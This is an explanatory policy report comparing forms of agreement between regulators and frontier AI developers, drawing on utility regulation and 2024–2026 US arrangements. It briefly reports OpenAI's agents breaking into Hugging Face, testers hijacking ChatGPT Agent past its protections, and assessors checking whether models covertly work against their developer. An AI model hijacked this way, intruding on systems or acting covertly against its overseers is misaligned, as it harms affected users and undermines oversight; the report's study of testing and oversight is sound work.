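# Forms of agreement between regulators and frontier AI developers, and how long they last

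## Regulators, licences and contracts

Most companies operate under general law, which applies the same rules to every firm in an industry, but governments set individual terms for some. A power company may hold a licence, which is permission to operate with conditions attached. It may also have a contract with the state, or a regulator may decide every few years what it can charge. Utilities, which supply essential services such as power or water, usually with little competition and under public regulation, have had such arrangements for over a century. Governments have begun to make similar arrangements with the developers of the most advanced AI systems.

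A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes the UK government's definition of frontier AI, which covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. A company whose models fall behind the most advanced ones therefore stops being a frontier developer.

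Few companies develop frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the number in the United States at five to ten. The LessWrong essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six, presumably because it includes only companies closer to the leader. Legislators set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with at least 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but lets the developer argue otherwise.

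### Why write terms for one company

The case for regulating AI companies starts from the difficulty of regulating individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen outside a California bill from the same year that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Other risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret from a foreign state, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together, for example if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other is much weaker but holds data on biological weapons.

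Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore have the law apply to any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier research, and cover its conduct as a whole. They compare this with banking, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next.

This argument supports one statute for a class of large developers, but it does not justify separate terms for each, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that it does. Separate terms require some reason to think that the companies differ in ways a common rule would miss. Bank supervision offers one. In 2014, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, so that each team would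 know its own bank's systems, culture and key people. A government could do the same for frontier developers because there are so few of them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also lends support to separate terms. It assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate than at writing detailed practices for it. If two developers contain the same hazard by different methods, terms written for each can hold each to its own method.

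The obvious objection to negotiating terms with each company separately is that companies posing the same risk should have the same duties, and separate terms will differ for reasons unrelated to risk, such as better lawyers or political connections. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, favours giving public supervisors wide discretion over each developer. He concedes that such discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and that supervisors may grow deferential towards an industry that can pay them far more than the state does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience points to a clear conflict of interest when AI companies help to settle the details of their own regulation.

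*Regulation by Contract* (Bakovic, Tenenbaum and Woolf, 2003), a World Bank study of electricity, reports that investors and governments negotiated many long-term power purchase contracts without competitive bidding. In Guatemala, Pakistan and elsewhere, new governments or opposition parties later alleged that the prices reflected corruption or incompetence. In France, similar allegations about water contracts led to a 1994 law that made municipalities advertise, compare bids and report their reasons.

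There is evidence that regulators' discretion does not always favour powerful firms. Grandy and Hiatt studied the approval of hydroelectric plants in the United States from 1978 to 2014 and found that more discretion for state agencies helped new ventures relative to established firms. They argue that officials with room to interpret policy followed a professional ethic of public service, and that incumbents lost political influence. But those officials were ruling on applications to build plants, which differs from negotiating special terms with one company. The charge of favouritism is strongest where the bargaining is secret, and regulators could answer much of it by publishing each agreement and offering the same terms to any rival.

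### What a utility regulator does

In the United States, state legislatures give a commission authority over the rates and services of utilities, as EPA's *Overview of Electric Utility Policies* (2022) explains. They do this because utilities are monopolies. RAP's *Electricity Regulation in the United States*, a handbook from an advisory group, describes a single provider selling on terms that customers can hardly negotiate. A household served by one set of wires cannot switch to another provider. The state grants the company its monopoly, the company accepts an obligation to serve, and the commission approves rates that must be "just and reasonable", a standard phrase that NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies* also uses.

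The simplest price calculation adds the reasonable cost of running the system to a fair return on the money invested in it. Suppose a network costs $300 million a year to run, has $1 billion invested in it, and the commission thinks 7% a year is a fair return. Leaving tax and depreciation aside, the company may collect $370 million a year. If it expects to sell 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in that time, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The commission has to judge which costs were reasonable and what return is fair. It also has to define the company's duty to serve, including whom it must connect, how reliable the supply must be and what the company pays if it fails to meet these requirements.

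The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission calls this exchange of duties for revenue a "Regulatory Compact" and describes it as a framework that state law established. The compact has been less clearly defined for the country as a whole. Bakovic and colleagues note that no single document contained it. When governments introduced retail competition in the late 1990s, companies claimed that the compact entitled them to recover investments that the change had made uneconomic, and the two sides disagreed about whether a compact existed at all.

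Investors dislike depending so heavily on a regulator's judgement, since the regulator can refuse to raise prices after they have built the plant. One remedy is an independent regulator. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that European governments created such agencies partly to make their promises to investors believable. Another remedy is a contract, typically for four to eight years, that fixes how prices are calculated but not the prices themselves. Costs that the company can control follow an index or a target, and the company passes its other costs on to customers.

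### Four forms of agreement, on two scales

Economists who study utilities separate the content of regulation, such as pricing rules, from the restraints on those who apply it. *The Institutions of Regulation* adopts Levy and Spiller's (1994) idea that pricing rules have an effect only once the restraints are in place. Levy and Spiller found that many procedures can work if something restrains arbitrary action, and that a credible commitment may require inflexible rules.

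Agreements can therefore be compared on two scales. The first is who can change the terms, ranging from the company alone, to both sides together, to an outside body that can overrule the company. The second is how much discretion remains after signing, meaning how many decisions must still be made before anyone knows what the company must do.

A *voluntary agreement* is a signed commitment that either side can leave without legal penalty. The agreements between AI developers and the US government's testing centre are voluntary. Because the company can leave, no change can bind it against its will, and it largely decides what any vague wording means.

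A *negotiated bilateral agreement* is a binding contract between a public authority and one company that sets the company's obligations and rights for a stated term. The version discussed here contains *fixed formulas*, rules that turn measured quantities into an obligation or entitlement without anyone making a new decision. Hong Kong regulates its electricity companies this way. In principle, both parties must agree to change the terms, but Bakovic and colleagues observe that governments usually reserve rights no commercial partner would have, such as amending the contract unilaterally or ending it early. This form leaves the least discretion, but some remains because a public body still has to check the measurements, impose penalties and reset the numbers in the formula when each period ends.

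In an *independent review*, a body that takes no direction from the company or a minister periodically sets the company's terms. *Statutory consultation* is the body's legal duty to publish a proposal, invite responses and take them into account before it decides. British water companies get their price limits from such reviews. The company has a right to be heard but cannot veto the decision. The body has wide discretion during a review, but only narrow discretion until the next one.

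In a *negotiated settlement*, a company and other parties, such as consumer advocates, draft and agree on terms that take effect only if a regulator with legal powers approves them. Such a settlement lies between a contract and a review on the first scale, and its place on the second depends on how precisely the parties write the terms.

Reviews and settlements require a statute, which many governments lack for AI. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the British government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not yet done so. A ministry without such a statute can use only voluntary agreements and, if it has the authority to sign them, contracts.

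Suppose a government wants outside testers to have access to a model before its release. The examples below write this duty in four ways to show the differences, using invented clauses and numbers. Each version has to define what counts as a new model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan explain is awkward because developers also make new systems by adjusting or combining old ones.

| Form | The duty as written | Who decides whether an upgrade is a new model |
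|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer intends to give testers early access to major new models. | The developer |
| Negotiated bilateral agreement with a fixed formula | Testers have access for 20 working days before release, plus 5 days for each listed hazard test on which the model scores above its predecessor. | Nobody afresh: the contract's definition holds until both sides amend it |
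| Independent review with statutory consultation | Testers have access for the period that the review body sets, which is 30 working days for the next four years. | The review body, at each review, after hearing responses |
| Negotiated settlement | Testers have access for 25 working days, as the developer and consumer groups proposed and the regulator ordered. | The parties propose a definition and the regulator accepts or rejects it |

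Under the formula, a model that scores higher on three tests gets 35 days without any argument, but a model that is dangerous in a way no listed test measures gets only 20. According to Schuett and colleagues, specific rules give certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

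### Durability

An agreement is durable if it still serves its purpose and its duties are enforced throughout its term, even if the parties have revised the text. Unchanged text is poor evidence of durability. For example, the threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in a US executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold has stayed the same, but the rule is going from covering a handful of systems to covering hundreds. Developers can also derive smaller models that keep much of a large model's ability but stay below the threshold.

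The access clause could likewise stop working without any change to its wording, if the developer starts calling its releases "updates" and the testers see none of them. By contrast, a utility contract whose numbers are reset every five years can keep doing what the parties signed it for.

So it matters a good deal how the text can be changed. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies can update their rules more quickly and easily than Congress can amend a statute. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's computing threshold itself, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

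### Where utilities and AI developers differ

Utility regulation mainly limits the price of a stable service. A kilowatt-hour will be the same in ten years, and both the regulator and the company can measure how many were supplied. AI oversight mainly limits risk from a product that keeps changing. Banks have standard estimates of possible losses and nuclear operators calculate the expected frequency of core damage, but *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to measure a frontier model's safety. The essay treats this as a reason for flexible supervision. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone drafting a fixed formula has the right quantity to put in it. According to the essay, the most serious risks are likely to arise during development, from models that a company uses internally before any release, so it is also uncertain when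 to inspect.

AI developers also compete with one another. A utility with a monopoly can usually recover the cost of a new duty from its customers, but if an AI developer holds a model back for 35 days, a rival may release first. Special terms for one water company rarely harm another, whereas lenient terms for one AI developer put its rivals at a disadvantage and strict terms help them. The complaint about equal treatment is therefore stronger in AI than among utilities, and a developer that has signed alone has a continuing reason to want its competitors bound or itself released.

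## What governments and frontier developers have signed so far

All the safety and testing agreements that frontier developers have made with the US government since 2024 are voluntary. A federal testing centre has agreements with individual companies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for early access to new models, and that September six companies signed a joint accord with him. State attorneys general have also obtained terms from OpenAI, but they used legal powers they already had. Developers have also made promises to outside evaluators and the public, most of which they can change on their own.

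### Agreements with the US testing centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 OpenAI offered the institute early access to its next frontier model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* dates the institute's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to that year. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well.

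According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their release and do related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it is trained to refuse such requests. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

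In its announcement, NIST did not specify a minimum period of access, a notice period for leaving, or what a company must do if testers find something dangerous. It spoke of "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the company decides what to do. NIST also said that the parties had drafted the agreements to be flexible so that they could respond to advances in AI. These agreements leave a great deal to discretion after signing.

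The two original agreements lasted about two years in their first form. NIST said the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the new administration's AI Action Plan, and it did not mention any failure in the testing. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither NIST nor Axios reports which terms changed. The number of evaluations suggests that the agreements still serve their purpose, but it is less clear whether anyone enforces them, since NIST has announced no penalty for a company that withholds a model.

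The best public evidence that the testing is useful comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In July 2025 the centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Its staff at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI chose which example to publish, but the example describes a weakness in its own product in detail, which makes it more credible than general praise for the partnership. The centre had early access, which helped its staff understand the design, but they attacked the version OpenAI had already released. The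 benefit therefore came from continuing contact with the company, and a fixed period of testing before release might have missed the flaws.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasts it with Biden's order, which placed requirements on developers and which Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025.

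Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes a voluntary review process. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold using a classified benchmark, which it builds with NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model". A developer that opts in gives the agencies access to such a model for up to 30 days before any wider release. The agencies see the model before the trusted partners with whom developers often share new models early, and they help to choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and another unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The signed order states that nothing in it authorises the government to require a licence or clearance for a new model.

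Under this arrangement, the NSA decides which models qualify, but the developer decides whether to take part. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so on its face a developer that allowed three days would comply. Keeping a test of hacking ability secret may be justified, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer released a model that should have been reviewed.

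On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework for carrying out the order and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Four days later Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether a developer is doing what it agreed to do.

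Some critics objected to the government's discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Companies that want federal contracts may also feel pressure to follow the framework, even though it is legally voluntary.

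### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers how companies control their own systems. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but do not appear in NIST's May announcement.

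According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train frontier models promise four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
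- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints much of the accord's wording. Internal controls must be "robust", and the auditor must assess whether they are "operating as intended". Each company designs its own controls, so the auditor assesses whether they work as that company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They promised only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

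The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they were committed to the steps regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord contains no penalties, and a company that hires an auditor does not have to publish the findings. An advantage over separate agreements is that six competitors accepted the same wording on the same day, so none can complain that a rival got easier terms on paper. Auditors using different methods could still treat the companies very unequally.

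The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

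These dates improve on the September text, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. The sequence is odd, though, because the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards are due. The White House did not describe their contents. A federal report on the risks and opportunities of AI should follow soon afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says Trump gave a new interagency group 120 days from early October to write it.

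### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said evaluators should have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

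OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
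| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run; OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
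| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and correct training | "Deep access", which neither company has defined closely |

Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. In an NPR report republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter the employees an investigator most needs to hear from.

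OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It also gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, none of which are available to outside testers using the public product. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, judges the programme more harshly than Mowshowitz does, but both describe the same restrictions.

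The publication rules give Apollo some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss its working conditions as an essential part of the agreement.

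Goodfire's work looks less like an audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and a company can meet that term while giving them far less access than an employee has. Signing an agreement with modest terms can therefore make it easier for a company to abandon a more demanding unwritten promise.

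### Promises that a company can rewrite alone

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A company can change its framework without any other party's agreement. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge that binds only one company becomes harder to keep as its rivals catch up.

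Anthropic announced that it had loosened commitments of this kind and explained why at length. Many other changes to safety frameworks have received much less attention. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions, tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change. The company might have announced the change, mentioned only the general class of commitments affected, or left it out.

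The strict rate of silent revision is the share of material changes that a company's account either omits or identifies only by class. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes. Anthropic made 86 material changes when it moved from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its account omitted 27 and identified another 31 only by class, so the strict rate is 67% (58 of 86) and the lenient rate is 31%. One of the omitted changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

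Across the 392 material changes in the eight revisions that companies explained at all, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version left only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not include this one.

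Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to just under half, so the figure does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu also compared weakenings with strengthenings directly and found that companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. They were more often silent about weakenings in seven of the eight revisions.

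The exact rates may not be reliable. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The strict rate also falls from 64% to 49% when whole sections are compared instead of single commitments. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their revisions. Even by the lenient measure, however, a reader who relied on the companies' accounts would have missed nearly a third of the material changes.

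The law has begun to slightly limit developers' freedom to revise their frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Both rules still allow a company to weaken its promises, and Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both. The proposed remedy is to require companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. Anthropic comes closest to doing this, having published marked-up texts for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

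### Can the accord slow a race?

If competition led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, an agreement that several competitors sign might work better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether the White House accord would slow development. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Finishing sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys the future value of all three.

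A company in the model delays by a month only if the delay reduces the risk by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and for competing companies it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *π* is the size of the prize as a share of what is at stake and *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a prize share of one half and *κ* at 0.075, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. Each company therefore demands a reduction in hazard of about 8.3% before it accepts a month's delay. A rule that set the same research share for everyone would remove the contest and make the companies count the whole hazard, so the hurdle would be only 0.25%. In Gan's main scenario the competing companies finish in 18 months with a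 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%.

The accord does not limit research, so the hurdle does not change and the companies go just as fast. Its audits could still make them put more effort into safety. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. If one company alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only partly, and the reduction in risk would be 27% of that under the common rule.

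Much of this follows from the assumptions. Gan assumes that the accord leaves research shares unchanged, which leads almost directly to the conclusion that it does not slow the race. In practice, an auditor might find a fault that leads a company to stop a training run and lose time, but the model leaves this out. Gan also chose the value of *κ* so that competing companies would use half their computing power for research, which makes the speed of the race an input. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the hurdle for competing companies is 1.7%, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. If that risk is below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. In the main scenario, the common rule cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, which is nearly a halt and far from anything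 the signatories have discussed.

The model is more useful for identifying a gap in the accord than for predicting its results. Audits can make each company more careful, but a careful company that waits still falls behind rivals that do not. Neither the accord nor any other agreement signed so far limits the pace of research.

### The case for voluntary agreements

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and argues that these commitments are what actually governs the most capable systems, although they are the weakest design of the six. But a government that waited for a statute instead would see less of the models companies released in the meantime.

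Voluntary terms are also quick to agree on. OpenAI announced its four assessors seven weeks after signing the accord, and the first deadlines for all six companies fall about three months after they signed. Passing a statute usually takes much longer, even before an agency writes rules under it.

Companies may also show more to a partner than to an inspector. OpenAI let government staff attack ChatGPT Agent and published what they found, though no law required it to do either, and developers regularly give NIST models without their usual safeguards. A company that expected a fine for each flaw might supply only what the law required and dispute every finding. This argument applies best to faults the company wants to fix, such as a security hole that would harm its customers. When a finding would delay a profitable release, the company's interest differs from the tester's, and a voluntary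 agreement gives the tester no power to make the company act.

Perhaps the best reason to start with voluntary agreements is that nobody yet knows what a good legal duty would look like. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They spent six days on site in total and, according to Mother Jones, had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A legislator drafting a right of access a month earlier would probably have specified a number of days. The investigation suggests that the law should also provide for enough staff and reliable tools to search the records.

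But legislators can learn only from what the parties make public. Apollo and Transluce plan to publish their findings, and Apollo can describe what it could not examine. The administration has kept much of its early-access framework confidential, and the accord's signatories can keep their audit reports private. Agreements of this kind may also reduce the pressure for a law. Crowell & Moring observes that the White House chose self-policing while calls for regulation were growing, and the signatories set no date for turning their four layers of control into legal duties.

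## Who gains the upper hand after signing

A binding contract could settle much of what the voluntary agreements leave to the company, but only for events its drafters foresaw. A testing contract written in early 2022 would probably have had no clause on products like ChatGPT Agent, whose protections government testers defeated three years later. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Crocker and Masten (1996) explain in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* that a clause for every contingency would cost too much to write, and that courts would struggle to interpret and enforce the result.

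An incomplete contract can hold both sides to terms that no longer make sense, while its vague passages make it easier for each side to evade its duties. The parties can instead agree on a procedure for settling terms later. They can also sign for a shorter period, but then they must bargain again sooner, perhaps when one of them has nobody else to deal with. The side that can walk away more easily will usually negotiate better terms.

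### Competing for the contract

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz argued that a city could use competitive bidding instead of a regulator to keep a natural monopoly from overcharging. A natural monopoly is a service that one company can supply more cheaply than several, and most economists at the time thought it needed a regulator. Demsetz reasoned that a city that needs only one supplier can still invite many companies to bid and give the contract to the one that offers the lowest price. With enough bidders, competition would push the price towards cost before anyone signed.

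Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied with the case of cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids for a 15-year franchise, which would go to the company offering the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The price of extra services and yearly changes to the basic fee were to be agreed later. As Crocker and Masten retell the case, this simple test for choosing a winner encouraged misleading bids, and the city and the winner then argued about price, quality and delays. The contract provided for damages and termination if the company was late, but the city proved unable or unwilling to transfer the company's assets to another operator, so it could only regulate the company or put up with its behaviour as a monopolist.

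Williamson acknowledged that one city might not be typical, and later studies of cable television gave Demsetz more support. Robin Prager found that most franchises in 92 Massachusetts communities attracted adequate competition and that winners did not systematically break their promises. Mark Zupan also found little opportunism, which he credited to penalty clauses and the companies' concern for their reputations. But only 7 of 3,516 communities had replaced their cable company when its franchise came up for renewal. In a wider survey by Prager, more than a fifth of communities reported major disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems. Crocker and Masten object that neither Prager nor Zupan compared franchises with regulation of the same service, so their studies could not show whether regulation would have worked better.

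More recently, London Underground invited bids for a thirty-year contract to run and renew its electricity network, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that it did not run into Oakland's problems. Bidding can therefore work for a long contract, at least when the buyer knows what it needs. This is harder in AI oversight, because the buyer cannot yet specify what a safe model is.

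Victor Goldberg, also writing in 1976, questioned whether Demsetz's contract would really replace regulation. A long contract for a changing service needs someone to adjust prices, carry out audits and settle disputes. Goldberg therefore described regulation as an administered contract, in which a commission adjusts the terms between a company and its customers over time. The problems, he wrote, "are intrinsic to the service, not to the act of regulation itself". A government that signs a contract with a company still has to choose whether a court or a regulator will fill gaps in the contract.

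According to George Priest, whose history Crocker and Masten summarise, nineteenth-century American cities bought gas, water and street railway services through franchises that typically ran for 20 to 30 years. When companies performed badly, the cities wrote more detailed contracts. When those failed too, they wrote looser ones and left council committees or arbitrators to settle the details, so the state commissions of the early 1900s were a smaller change than they appear.

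### How much each side can take

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who cannot easily switch to someone else or who has already made a sunk investment, meaning one they cannot recover. Suppose a company spends 100 on a plant with no other use. Running the plant costs 20, and a public authority has promised revenue of 130, which leaves a profit of 10. Before building, the company would refuse any offer below 120. After building, it cannot recover the 100, so it is better off running the plant than closing it as long as revenue is above 20. The authority can therefore take back up to 110 of the 130 it promised.

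A company that expects this may never build. If it thinks the authority will cut the payment to 20 with probability *p*, its expected revenue is 130 − 110*p*. This is at least 120 only if *p* is at most 1/11, so a one-in-ten chance of hold-up would stop a project that both sides want.

The company is safer if its plant has another use. If the plant could earn 70 elsewhere after running costs, the company would leave once the authority's payment fell below 90, so the authority could take only 40. A long contract also helps if a court will enforce it. Paul Joskow studied 277 contracts between coal mines and power companies and found that the contracts lasted longer where the parties had invested more in facilities useful only for trading with each other.

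A government can also be stuck with its supplier. Suppose a rival would supply the same service for 130, but switching would cost the government another 50 to retrain staff and rebuild its systems. The existing supplier can then raise its price to almost 180 without losing the government's business. If nobody enforces the contract, the payment could end up anywhere between 20 and 180. In an AI agreement, either side might ask for something other than money, such as fewer days of testing or permission to use a model for more purposes.

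The political economist Raymond Vernon described the company's side of this problem as an "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), drawing on foreign investment in mines and oil fields. A government offers generous terms to attract an investor who might go elsewhere. Once the mine is producing, the risk has passed and the investor cannot move the mine. The terms now look too generous, so the government asks for more.

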